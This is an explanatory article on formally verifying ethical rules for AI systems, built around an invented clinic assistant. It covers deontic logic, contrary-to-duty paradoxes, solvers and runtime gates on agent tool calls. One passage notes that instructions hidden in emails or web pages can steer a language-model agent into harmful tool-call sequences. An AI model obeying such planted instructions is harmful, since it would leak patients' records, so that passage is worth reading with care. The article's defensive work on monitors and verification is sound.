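# Formal verification of ethical constraints in AI systems

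## What it means to prove that a system follows an ethical rule

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system satisfies a stated rule in every case the model allows. Chip designers and builders of aircraft controllers have long relied on it. Since the mid-2000s, a much smaller group of researchers has tried to apply it to ethical rules, for instance to prove that a hospital robot will never withhold pain relief when its rules forbid doing so, or that an office assistant will never pass on a confidential file. The work draws on logic, software engineering, and the part of moral philosophy that tries to state duties exactly.

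To prove that a system follows an ethical rule is to prove that a model satisfies a specification. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes this as M ⊨ P, or "M satisfies P". M is the model, a mathematical description that the checker examines in place of the real system. (In machine learning, "model" usually means a trained network instead.) P is the specification, which states the rule in a language with an exact meaning. Many cases also need a description E of the system's surroundings, and the claim becomes E, M ⊨ P. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification in the same terms, as a procedure that takes a system model, an environment model and a property and returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. Some tools also provide a proof with a "yes".

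### An invented clinic

Suppose a clinic runs an AI assistant that handles requests for patient records. The clinic and its rules are hypothetical.

- Consent rule: the assistant must not disclose a patient's record without the patient's consent.
- Notification rule: if it discloses a record without consent, it must notify the patient.
- False-alarm rule: if it does not disclose a record without consent, it must not send a notification.
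- Emergency exception: when a life is in danger, the assistant may disclose without consent.

The smallest useful model of this has four predicates, terms that are true or false of a situation: the patient has consented, a life is in danger, the assistant discloses, and the assistant notifies. That gives sixteen situations, which a program can check instantly. If the emergency exception lifts only the consent rule, seven of the sixteen comply. If it also lifts the duty to notify, eight do. The English wording allows either reading, and computation cannot settle which one the clinic meant. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the general point that when a requirement exists only in natural language, proof cannot in general establish that the formal version is faithful to it, so someone with the authority to judge must decide.

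The notification rule is also awkward because it is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises from the breach of another duty. Such duties have long caused problems in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

### What the tools take in and return

A model checker takes a model, made of states and the possible steps between them, and a property, usually written in temporal logic (a logic for statements about sequences of states, with terms such as "always" and "eventually"). It explores every state the system can reach and either confirms the property or returns a run that breaks it. Suppose the clinic's assistant looks up consent, fetches the record and then sends it. A model checker would find the run in which the patient withdraws consent after the lookup but before the assistant sends the record. Checking becomes harder as the model grows, because each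 additional yes-or-no predicate can double the number of states. Twenty predicates allow more than a million states.

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Lean, takes definitions, a theorem and a proof written by a person or another program. It accepts the proof only if every step follows by its rules, and otherwise reports where the proof fails. A proof can cover a clinic with any number of patients because it is a general argument rather than a check of each case. A failed proof does not show that the theorem is false, since there may be a correct proof that nobody has found yet. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, therefore want to use provers and model finders together. A model finder looks for a countermodel, a situation in which all the premises hold and the conclusion does not.

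An SMT solver, such as Z3, takes logical and arithmetical constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or determines that no such values exist. On hard problems, it may do neither. To prove that code follows a rule, an engineer uses the solver to search for a violation. Suppose that consent is valid for fewer than 365 days, but the assistant's code still accepts it on day 365. The engineer searches for a day on which the code permits disclosure but the consent is no longer valid, and the solver returns 365. Once the engineer corrects the code, the solver determines that the same query has no solution, which proves that the code follows the rule.

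A runtime monitor checks a system's actual events against a rule, one at a time, and returns a verdict on the run so far. If it sits between a proposed action and its execution, it can also block the action. It needs no model of how the system decides, but its verdict covers only the run it observes. It may need to check earlier steps as well as the latest one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction hidden in an email or a web page can steer a language-model agent into a harmful series of tool calls (requests to run outside functions), each ordinary on its own. For the clinic's assistant, opening a record and sending an email are both routine, but the sequence could be harmful. Rules that require an action also need a deadline if a monitor is to detect violations. No finite run can violate "the assistant eventually notifies the patient",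 since the notification might still come, but a monitor can check "within 24 hours".

### Proof and testing

A test checks the system on chosen cases, while a proof covers every case in the model. Wing notes that nobody could finish testing a system with a large or infinite state space. Bringsjord and colleagues distinguish the two by type of inference. Testing is inductive, so a system can pass every trial and still fail the next time it is used, while a proof is deductive. The clinic's engineers could run ten thousand test requests and see no fault if no test patient withdrew consent in the seconds between lookup and sending.

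Unlike proofs, tests can be run on the real system. A proof is only as good as its model, a caveat that *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) applies to all its own results. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a research workshop, describes a robot arm that grasps debris in space. Its engineers formalized 20 requirements, checked them with a program verifier and runtime monitors, and ran the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. The experiments exposed gaps between requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware could do. A proof about the software is unlikely to reveal a limit of the gripper. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) likewise calls testing crucial for critical systems, although testing yields no formal guarantee.

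*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", so the guarantee depends on those assumptions being true. In the clinic, one assumption would be that the consent field in the database is up to date. If a clerk forgets to enter a withdrawal of consent, the system will still release the record, even though the proof is valid.

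### Explicit rules and learned weights

The difficulty of a proof depends heavily on how the system makes its choices. Symbolic AI reasons with explicit statements and rules. A symbolic version of the clinic's assistant would contain a rule that if a request arrives and the stored beliefs include the patient's consent, the assistant sends the record. A checker can work through every combination of beliefs that could trigger that rule. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) call such a program a rational agent, meaning one with explicit reasons for its choices, and contrast it with systems controlled by neural networks, whose reasons are often opaque.

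Numerical weights set during training determine a neural network's behaviour. The network is still a mathematical function, so proof is possible in principle. One obstacle is its size. Wing describes a deep network, crudely, as a mass of if-then-else statements that no person would be likely to write. Another obstacle is that there may be no specification to check the network against. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a component that distinguishes humans from other objects in a camera image. They suggest that engineers may not need to, and could instead require the whole vehicle to keep a minimum distance from any object. Consent is also hard to specify, because nobody can define exactly which text inputs to a language model are ones in which the patient has consented.

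According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, symbolic approaches are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better. Much of the research places a symbolic component around a learned one to gain some of the advantages of both.

### Four things a proof can be about

Two systems may both be called "formally verified" even though the proofs are about quite different things. A proof can be about the rulebook, a symbolic decision-maker, a neural network or a single proposed action.

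A proof about the rulebook shows that the rules are consistent or that some conclusion follows from them. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) built LogiKEy, a framework for analyzing ethical and legal theories with off-the-shelf theorem provers and model finders. In the clinic's case, one would ask whether any situation requires the assistant both to notify and not to notify. Such a proof doesn't require the assistant to exist, so it doesn't show how any system behaves. But the other kinds of proof depend on it, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the rulebook were contradictory, a robot allowed to do whatever is provably permissible could do anything.

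For a symbolic decision-maker, the proof covers what the system decides given its beliefs. Fisher and colleagues checked a program for controlling an unmanned aircraft against three of the British Rules of the Air. They formalized one rule as the requirement that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance. They state explicitly that the guarantee does not extend to the effects of the agent's decisions. A verified clinic assistant would never send a record in an ordinary case unless it believed consent had been given, but that belief could be false. The proof also does not show that the rules are good, though the verification process can reveal inconsistencies among them.

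For neural networks, the provable properties mostly relate numerical inputs to numerical outputs. The NSF workshop report gives two examples. Local robustness means that small changes to an input leave the output the same. Input-output properties tie a range of inputs to a range of acceptable outputs, as in ACAS Xu, a family of networks for preventing mid-air collisions. If the clinic used a small network to sort scanned consent forms into signed and unsigned, a robustness proof could show that slight differences in brightness never change the answer for a given form. The answer might still be wrong, and the proof would not cover what the rest of the assistant does with it. Wing adds that a claim about a learned component should state its assumptions about data, written D, M ⊨ P, because nobody expects the component to work on all conceivable data. In her account, how to trust the description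 of D is an open problem. The Singapore Consensus holds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the largest systems.

Checking a single proposed action means determining whether it obeys the rules, given the current facts. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into gates that allow or block each tool call, using facts from real tool results and user messages and never the language model's own claims. If no action can bypass the gate, and its facts and rules are right, every tool call that goes through complies with the policies, regardless of which network proposed it. The main attraction of this approach is that a simple gate can constrain a complex network. However, engineers learn little about the network itself, which may keep proposing forbidden disclosures. A gate that can only allow or block calls also cannot make the assistant send a required notification.

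### Origins

The proposal to control robots by machine-checked ethical proofs dates from 2005, when Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello presented *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* at an AAAI symposium. In an article the following year, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that robots perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. Their example has two robots in an intensive-care ward. One could end a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could delay an expensive painkiller. Of four candidate ethical codes, only the one that forbids both acts allows a prover to derive the best outcome. The derivation assumes that the robots meet their strictest obligations, so it proves something about the code but does not prove that the robots obey it. Work on verifying autonomous agents, such as that of Fisher and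 colleagues, addresses this assumption by checking the agent's program. Such work limits verification to what the system knows, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) later recommended the same limit because it spares engineers from modelling the real environment. In a more recent example of the symbolic approach, *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) ran a model checker on a decision model built from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions.

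Since 2025, much of the effort has moved to language-model agents, which companies have begun to deploy widely and which act through tool calls. These agents usually have no symbolic decision-maker to verify, so researchers check their actions instead. *NOMOS* lists several recent attempts: guard code generated automatically from policy documents, access rules verified by a theorem prover, and constraints checked by an SMT solver at each call. *Soteria* (2026) checks the agent's whole plan before any of it runs and rejects it if any possible course of events might break a policy rule. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for proofs about which systems and data an agent can reach, but acknowledges that these cannot remove every risk. The rules have also become more mundane than the 2006 robots' dilemma of whether to kill one patient to save five. One system on the *NOMOS*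 list enforces the policies of an airline's service desk.

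## Writing obligations, exceptions and priorities in logic

Someone has to write the clinic's rulebook in a language with an exact meaning before anyone can check it. Ordinary propositional logic, with its "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", can describe what the assistant does but cannot express that it ought to have done something else. Deontic logic can. Georg Henrik von Wright published the first plausible system of deontic logic in 1951, and logicians still disagree about how to extend it to ordinary rules like the clinic's.

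### Standard deontic logic

The usual starting point is standard deontic logic (SDL). It adds the operator O, read as "it ought to be that", to propositional logic and uses O to define two more operators. Something is forbidden if its negation is obligatory (Fp = O¬p) and permitted if its negation is not obligatory (Pp = ¬O¬p).

The operators get their meaning from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, worlds in which everything is as it ought to be. Op is true at a world if p holds in all of its ideal alternatives, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. On top of the laws of propositional logic, Benzmüller and colleagues, whose LogiKEy framework can run SDL among other logics, give two axioms:

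- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case.
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Another rule makes every logical truth obligatory. Axiom D corresponds to the requirement that each world have at least one ideal alternative. If the assistant ought to notify and ought not to notify, then in every ideal alternative it both notifies and does not notify. This is impossible in any world, so there would be no ideal alternative, as *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) explains.

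Even this small system has odd consequences. "The assistant notifies the patient" logically implies "the assistant notifies the patient or deletes the file". So if the assistant ought to notify the patient, SDL implies that it ought to notify the patient or delete the file. The original obligation still holds, so deleting the file without notifying the patient would violate it. But a program that picked one derived obligation and looked for the easiest way to satisfy it could delete the file.

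### Chisholm's paradox at the clinic

Rules about what to do after a breach cause much more trouble. Let d mean that the assistant discloses a record without consent, and n that it notifies the patient. Leave emergencies aside for now, and suppose a disclosure has happened. The most natural translation of the rules is:

1. O¬d (the consent rule)
2. O(¬d → ¬n) (the false-alarm rule)
3. d → On (the notification rule)
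4. d (what happened)

Axiom K turns line 2 into O¬d → O¬n. Together with line 1, that gives O¬n, so the assistant ought not to notify. Lines 3 and 4 give On, so it ought to notify. Axiom D rules out having both obligations. The formal version is therefore inconsistent, although the clinic's staff would find no contradiction in their rules or in the incident report. A prover could use the inconsistency to derive a permission to disclose every record in the clinic.

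Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963 with the example of a man who ought to help his neighbours and, if he goes, ought to tell them he is coming. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, set two conditions for a good translation: the four sentences must be consistent, and none may follow from another. They show that no translation into SDL meets both. Rewriting line 2 as ¬d → O¬n, to match line 3, makes it follow from line 4 alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true. Rewriting line 3 as O(d → n), to match line 2, makes it follow from line 1. Line 1 also implies O(d → x) for any x, so the rewritten notification rule is useless as guidance after a breach.

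An engineer might accept the first rewriting if the program can always determine whether d is true, since it then gives the right answer in each case. It fails on questions about cases that have not occurred. After a disclosure, for example, it also makes the statement "if there had been no disclosure, the assistant ought to notify" true.

### Obligations under a condition

According to Loewer and Belzer, most deontic logicians blame the translation of lines 2 and 3. Dyadic deontic logic expresses both lines with a single two-place operator, O(q/p), read as "q is obligatory given p". The plain obligation Op becomes shorthand for O(p/⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth. The clinic's rules are now O¬d, O(¬n/¬d) and O(n/d).

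In the best-known version, the meaning comes from a ranking of worlds from better to worse. O(q/p) is true if the best of the worlds where p holds are all worlds where q holds. For the clinic, put "no disclosure, no notice" at the top, and "disclosure with notice" above "disclosure without notice". The best worlds overall contain no disclosure, the best worlds without disclosure contain no notice, and the best worlds with disclosure contain a notice. All three rules are therefore true together, and they remain true when d is a fact. (The false alarm, a notice with no disclosure, can go anywhere below the top. The rules don't settle whether it is worse than a disclosure that the assistant owns up to.)

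This consistency requires giving up factual detachment, the step from d and O(n/d) to the conclusion that the assistant ought to notify, which most people would make without thinking. The ranking does support deontic detachment, the step from O¬d and O(¬n/¬d) to O¬n. Loewer and Belzer note that no consistent extension of SDL can have both. So after a breach, the only unconditional conclusion about notices is that the assistant ought not to send one, and a program that acted on its unconditional obligations would not send notice of the leak.

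Some logicians instead keep factual detachment and drop the deontic kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* objects to this using the rule that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If detachment requires only that he is going to kill her, he acquires a duty to kill her gently while he could still refrain from killing her at all. A common compromise permits factual detachment only once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Then O(n/d) yields On after the record has gone out, but not while the assistant could still hold it back. An engineer's model must therefore include when disclosure becomes irreversible.

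Under this compromise, the assistant gets the right instruction, but the formula for the duty it broke, O¬d, is no longer true. In system E, a dyadic logic by Lennart Åqvist that Benzmüller and colleagues implemented, whatever is settled counts as obligatory. O¬d therefore fails once the leak is settled, provided there is at least one best world.

Loewer and Belzer's own solution attaches a time to each obligation. Before the leak, the assistant ought not to disclose and ought not to notify. After it, the assistant ought to notify. These obligations don't conflict, because they hold at different times, and an auditor can still look up the earlier one. This suits the clinic, where the notice follows the leak. It helps less with an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, a neighbourhood ordinance under which there ought to be no dogs, no warning signs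 if there are no dogs, and warning signs if there are dogs. A street with a dog raises the same puzzle, although it involves no sequence of events. The entry lists temporal solutions alongside others that change the operator, change the conditional or bring in agents, and none of these has become standard.

### Norms as inputs and outputs

Input/output logic drops the assumption, shared by the approaches so far, that norms can be true. A clerk can obey or break the instruction "do not disclose records", but it makes little sense to ask whether the instruction is true. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, therefore treat each norm as a pair (a, x), meaning "in situation a, bring about x". The logic takes the facts as input and returns the current obligations as output.

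The clinic's rulebook becomes the three pairs (⊤, ¬d), (¬d, ¬n) and (d, n). In the simplest version, one takes everything that follows from the facts, collects the second member of each pair whose first member is among these consequences, and adds whatever follows from the collected members. With d as the input, the output contains ¬d and n, so the assistant should not have disclosed, and it should notify. A stronger version, called reusable output, feeds the obligations back in as if they were facts. Then ¬d triggers the false-alarm rule, and the paradox returns because the output contains both n and ¬n.

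The remedy is to remove just enough norms to make the output consistent with the facts. Here only the consent rule must be removed, and the remaining norms yield n. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, treats Chisholm's original case the same way and gets the matching result. He also notes that a violated obligation disappears from the output even though it is still in force in principle. A designer could run both versions, using the constrained output to choose the next action and the simplest output to log the violation.

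Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge that their method's results can depend on how a rule is worded, and they illustrate this with rules for a holiday cottage. The cottage should have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have a fence and a warning sign. Given a dog, the method requires a fence and a sign. If the first rule is split into "no fence" and "no dog", its meaning stays the same, but the method produces two rival answers, one requiring a fence and a sign and the other requiring no fence. They ask whether this dependence on wording is a virtue or a vice. For verification it looks like a vice, since two drafters could agree on what every rule means and still get different results.

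These logics can run on a computer. Steen's program *rio* breaks the calculation into ordinary propositional satisfiability problems and returns a finite list from which all current obligations follow. This suits an agent entering a new situation, because the agent would otherwise have to guess possible duties and test them one at a time.

### Rules about time

The clinic's rules also depend on the order of events. Consent must hold when the record leaves, and the notice must come afterwards. Temporal logic can express both requirements as properties of runs.

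A rule of the form "never do X", such as "whenever the assistant sends a record, consent holds at that moment", is a safety property. If a run violates it, some finite part of the run shows the violation, and nothing later can repair it. A rule of the form "eventually do Y", such as a duty to notify with no deadline, is a liveness property. No finite run can violate it, so a counterexample must be an endless run, which a model checker usually presents as a loop that the system could repeat forever without doing Y. Adding a deadline to such a rule makes it a safety property.

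Rulebooks need requirements to act as well as prohibitions, because an assistant that never does anything satisfies every rule of the form "never do X". *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives examples of both in the style of PSL, a property language from chip design. One allows a dangerous action only while the variable "authorized" is true. A separate state machine sets that variable after valid human approval. Another requires assistance within two steps after a threat to life is detected.

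Temporal logic alone does not rank runs that violate a property. If an engineer combines the consent and notification rules into one property, any run with an unauthorized disclosure violates it, and the checker reports the same failure whether or not the patient is later notified. The engineer can check the two rules separately or use a logic with both temporal and deontic operators. Van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, combine "always going to be" and "always has been" with "the agent ought to see to it that". Their logic can express the rule that, at any future time, if the assistant discloses information without consent, it ought to see to it that it later notifies the patient. They prove that the formulas derivable from their axioms are exactly those true in every model of the logic. One of the axioms is that an agent can always do what it ought to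 do.

### Exceptions

The emergency exception permits an assistant to disclose a record to save a life, so that disclosure breaks no rule. The notification rule applies when an assistant has disclosed a record without such a reason. Notifying the patient limits the damage, but the disclosure is still a violation. If both rules are encoded the same way, some violations will be classified as permitted, or some permitted disclosures as violations.

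Dyadic logic with a single ranking handles breaches better than exceptions. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, explains why with an example from the philosopher John Horty. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. On a single ranking, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but everybody does in the best asparagus worlds. So none of the best worlds contains asparagus, which implies that you ought not to be served any. If the clinic made disclosure a duty in emergencies, the same reasoning would imply that nobody's life ought to be in danger. A reviewer might miss the faulty inference because its conclusion sounds reasonable.

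General rules should still extend to special cases by default. A child told not to eat with her fingers assumes that this applies at a picnic too, until someone says otherwise. So the logic has to let new information cancel an earlier conclusion, which classical logic never does. Parent's proposal ranks worlds separately by how normal they are and by how good they are. A world does not count as violating a general rule if it complies with a more specific rule that overrides it. One obligation overrides another if three conditions hold:

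- the two obligations cannot both be fulfilled;
- the overriding obligation applies in a narrower set of situations;
- it is possible to be in those situations without having broken the other obligation.

The last condition separates exceptions from duties that apply after a breach. A duty to disclose when a life is in danger meets this condition, since a life can be in danger before anyone has disclosed anything. The rule "if you disclose without consent, disclose only the page requested" also conflicts with the consent rule and is narrower, but it applies only when the consent rule has already been broken. It therefore doesn't override the consent rule, and the disclosure still counts as a violation.

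A rule that holds unless something overrides it is a defeasible rule. Answer set programming is a practical way to run such rules. It has two kinds of negation. In the notation of *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), "not p" means that nothing in the program establishes p, while "-p" means that p is definitely false. Reading ":-" as "if", the clinic's rules look like this:

```
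forbidden(disclose) :- not consent, not exception.
exception           :- life_in_danger.
must_notify         :- disclosed, not consent.
```

The solver looks for answer sets, which are roughly the smallest sets of statements that satisfy every rule whose conditions hold in them. With no facts, nothing establishes consent or an exception, so the only answer set contains the ban on disclosure. If the fact life_in_danger is added, the program derives an exception instead of the ban. If the assistant then discloses the record, the last line still requires a notice. Adding "not exception" to that line would lift this duty too. The clinic's English wording allows either reading, so the programmer has to choose one. A new exception, such as a court order, takes one more line and no change to the old ones. SLEEC rules, a notation for social, legal and ethical requirements, attach exceptions in a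 similar way with the word "unless".

The choice of negation matters for safety. The program above treats a missing report of danger as no danger, so a broken alarm would leave the ban in place during an emergency. If the first line instead required "-life_in_danger", the ban would apply only when someone had ruled out danger. A missing report would then produce no ban, and the designer would have to decide what the assistant does in that case.

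The same tools can handle duties that arise when another duty is breached. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) writes obligations as constraints on the possible answers and applies this to Chisholm's case, the asparagus example and the ordinance about dogs. In the dog example, the solver returns a dog and a warning sign if given a dog, and neither if given no dog. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* allows answers that violate obligations. Each obligation has a weight and a priority level, and the solver prefers answers with the least total weight of violations, giving precedence to the higher levels.

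### Strict priorities

Drechsler and Plump use priority levels instead of writing exceptions. They propose expressing selected moral values as properties that a machine can check, and checking them throughout an AI system's training and when it acts. Their demonstrator is a short C program that compares candidate actions, and they did not test it on a language model. Each action comes with true-or-false flags, such as "endangers human life" or "deliberate lie", which the program takes as given. How a real system would determine these flags is a separate problem.

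Each property has a priority number and may also be marked as hard. In their illustrative list, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, non-manipulation 60, truthfulness 50, privacy 40 and keeping commitments 30. Non-discrimination is hard. For an action a and a priority level Π, the program counts the violations at that level:

V_Π(a) = the number of properties with priority Π that a violates

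The comparison of two actions starts at the highest level and moves down until their numbers of violations differ. The action with fewer violations at that level is preferred, regardless of violations at lower levels.

In the main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life, and giving false information violates truthfulness. The violation counts already differ at level 100, so the program selects the lie without needing a rule that permits lying to save a life. The lie still counts as a violation, and the explanation can report it to show that there was a conflict. Similarly, in the clinic's emergency, withholding the record causes serious harm at level 90 and disclosing it violates privacy at level 40, so the program discloses it. The method also extends to whole runs, with a temporal monitor determining which properties each run violates.

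Hard rules come before all the levels, so marking a property as hard ranks it above every property that isn't. The program rejects an action that breaks a hard rule whenever some alternative breaks none. Drechsler and Plump illustrate this with a discriminatory action that would avoid a minor inconvenience, and few people would object to rejecting it. But protection of life is not hard in their list, so the program would also reject a discriminatory action that saved a life in favour of a non-discriminatory one that let the person die.

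If two actions have the same counts at every level, the program reports a tie instead of picking one. A person can then decide, or the designers can add a property that distinguishes the two. This is an advantage over a system that always produces an answer, because it shows where the rules do not determine which action to choose.

The obvious objection to strict priorities is that no number of lesser harms can outweigh a greater one. Suppose the assistant can prevent one serious injury only by lying, manipulating a relative, overriding a patient's decision, publishing confidential records and breaking a promise. Doing nothing has one violation at level 90, while the alternative has five at lower levels, so the program chooses the alternative. If the program added the priority numbers as weights, doing nothing would score 90 and the alternative 250, so it would choose to do nothing. Drechsler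 and Plump say that the numbers give only an order, and that priority 100 is not twice as valuable as priority 50, so the sum has no meaning in their scheme.

For some pairs of harms, most people want a strict order. No number of broken appointments justifies letting a patient die, for example. A strict order is harder to defend when an action only just counts as the greater harm. "Endangers human life" is either true or false, so an action that barely meets the definition is treated the same as one that is certain to kill.

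The flags also ignore how many people an action affects. Suppose one action endangers a hundred people, another endangers one person and involves a lie, and they are otherwise alike. Both have one violation at level 100, so the program compares them on truthfulness and picks the action that endangers a hundred people. A designer could add properties for the scale of a harm, but the published list has none.

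Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a total order may be too rigid and suggest several variants for later work. With a partial order, some properties would be unranked relative to each other, so the program would report more cases as undecided. Thresholds could let a lesser harm count for more once it became large enough. Replacing the yes-or-no flags with estimates of risk and of the probability of consequences would help with the borderline dangers and the numbers of people. Another option is weighted MaxSAT, which looks for the choice with the smallest total weight of violated constraints. With a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, the strict order is the special case in which each weight is larger than all the lower-priority weights combined. Smaller gaps between the weights would let several lesser harms outweigh a greater one, but someone would have to decide how much each harm weighs,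 including how many lies are as bad as an injury.

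## Checking the rules themselves by machine

Once rules have an exact meaning, a machine can check them for faults before anyone builds the system they will govern. It can work out what follows from the rules and check whether two of them conflict, whether one is redundant, and whether they allow a case the drafters meant to forbid.

Each of these checks is a search for a situation or a proof. Two rules conflict if, in some situation, the system cannot satisfy both. A rule is redundant if every way of breaking it also breaks another rule. A conclusion follows if no situation satisfies the rules and makes the conclusion false. Benzmüller and colleagues therefore want a checker to include both a model finder and a prover. They also want it to explain an inconsistency by returning a smallest set of conflicting norms, since knowing only that 200 rules are inconsistent doesn't help a drafter much.

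### A conflict in the clinic's rules

Suppose the clinic's rulebook has lost its emergency exception, and a doctor adds a rule that requires giving the record to the treating doctor in an emergency. The consent rule still forbids any disclosure without consent.

The obvious check is to write both rules as constraints on what the assistant does and ask an SMT solver whether they can hold together. They can. The solver may return a situation in which no life is in danger and the assistant discloses nothing. The emergency rule demands nothing there, so this query misses the problem. A better query looks for a situation in which the rulebook both requires and forbids giving the record to the treating doctor:

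```
(declare-const consent Bool)
(declare-const life_in_danger Bool)

(define-fun required  () Bool life_in_danger)
(define-fun forbidden () Bool (not consent))

(assert (and required forbidden))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

Z3 answers "sat", meaning that such a situation exists, and returns the assignment:

```
life_in_danger = true
consent        = false
```

This could be an unconscious patient who never signed the form. If the drafters restore the exception, "forbidden" becomes "no consent and no life in danger". The same query then returns "unsat", which proves the two rules never conflict in this model.

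The same method can find redundant rules. Suppose someone adds the rule "if a life is in danger and the patient has not consented, give the record to the treating doctor". The engineer has the machine search for a situation in which the new rule requires disclosure and the existing emergency rule doesn't. There is none, so the new rule is redundant.

Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026) encountered the weakness of the first query in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, which formalizes rules for systems that infer people's mental health from their financial data. Consent is valid only if the participant has the capacity to decide, is informed and acts voluntarily. Withdrawal ends consent for all later times, and the system must not collect or use data without valid consent. Z3 found that the rules could all hold at once, but Adedeji and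 colleagues call this result vacuous because, in the situation Z3 returned, the system collected or used no data and recorded no withdrawals.

They then gave Z3 a violating scenario for each rule, such as data collection without valid consent, and it returned "unsat" every time. A rule that the solver treats as a hard constraint always contradicts its own violation, so these tests mainly catch mistakes in writing the formulas. Their last test was more informative because it confirmed that the rules allow data collection when every requirement is met, so the rules are not consistent merely because they forbid everything.

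### LogiKEy and its three layers

The clinic example needs only a few true-or-false predicates. Ethical and legal theories usually also need to talk about all people, all data or all purposes, and they need a deontic logic that still works after a breach. LogiKEy is built for experimenting with such theories, and it has three layers:

- The bottom layer holds a deontic logic, or a combination of several logics.
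- The middle layer holds an ethical or legal theory written in that logic.
- The top layer holds an application, such as a component that assesses a smart home's proposed actions before they go ahead.

A problem in a higher layer can require the designer to revisit a lower one. For instance, if a data protection law comes out inconsistent, the fault may lie in the logic rather than the law.

Writing a new theorem prover for every deontic logic would take a lot of work. LogiKEy instead translates each logic into higher-order logic, a very expressive language that can quantify over properties as well as individuals and that already has good provers. The translation spells out what each operator means. A formula becomes a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. "p and q" becomes the function that returns true at exactly the worlds where both p and q hold. In system E,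 the dyadic logic based on a ranking of worlds, the conditional obligation O(q/p) becomes:

for every world w, if p holds at w, and w is at least as good as every world where p holds, then q holds at w

The translation of system E takes about 30 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Benzmüller and colleagues cite a pen-and-paper proof that the translation is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. They still recommend testing each translation on benchmark problems, because a pen-and-paper proof doesn't rule out bugs in the code.

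Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool passes a statement to several automatic provers and SMT solvers, while the model finder Nitpick looks for a countermodel. Either search can run out of time without an answer, since no algorithm can decide every question in higher-order logic. Nitpick also explores only finite models, so it found none when a master's student translated a logic of agency and time whose models have to be infinite.

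### Data protection after a breach

The first LogiKEy case study takes two duties from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Companies must process personal data lawfully, and if they have processed it unlawfully, they must erase it. A contract with the customer adds a third duty, to keep data that they have processed lawfully. In the example, a company has unlawfully processed the data of a man named Peter. Together, the three duties and this violation have the same structure as Chisholm's paradox.

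When the bottom layer is standard deontic logic, Nitpick finds no model of the rules and facts, and a prover derives a contradiction within milliseconds. The provers also derive that the company ought to erase Peter's data, that it ought not to erase it, and that it ought to be the case that someone kills Mary, who does not appear in the rules.

With system E in the bottom layer, Nitpick finds a model, so the rules and facts are consistent. It also finds a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary. The provers find no contradiction before they time out.

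None of the published queries in system E tests whether the company must now erase Peter's data. System E's unconditional verdict, that the company ought not to erase the data, is unhelpful, as it was with the clinic's notice.

### Proving an ethical theory's conclusions

The second case study checks a philosophical argument. Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency holds that every agent who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have rights to freedom and well-being. Gewirth argues for it roughly as follows:

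1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent who acts for a purpose, so every such agent has this right.

David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalized the argument in Isabelle. They combined an extended dyadic deontic logic with a logic for words such as "I", whose reference depends on the speaker. They defined a right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with it. They left "good", "freedom and well-being" and "interferes with" undefined, so only the axioms constrain what these terms mean.

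Isabelle verified the proof that every purposive agent has the right to freedom and well-being, and the automatic provers helped find and fix some minor problems in Gewirth's reasoning. The conclusion therefore follows from the stated axioms and definitions. One axiom, for example, says that freedom and well-being are necessary for any purpose, and another says that being an agent is essential to every agent.

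The most contested part of Gewirth's argument is the step from "I need this" to "others ought not to take it from me". In the formal version, that step depends on an axiom that links goodness to obligation and on a statement about when others interfere. A critic who thinks that one person's need gives nobody else a duty can still reject the conclusion, but must now identify the formula they reject.

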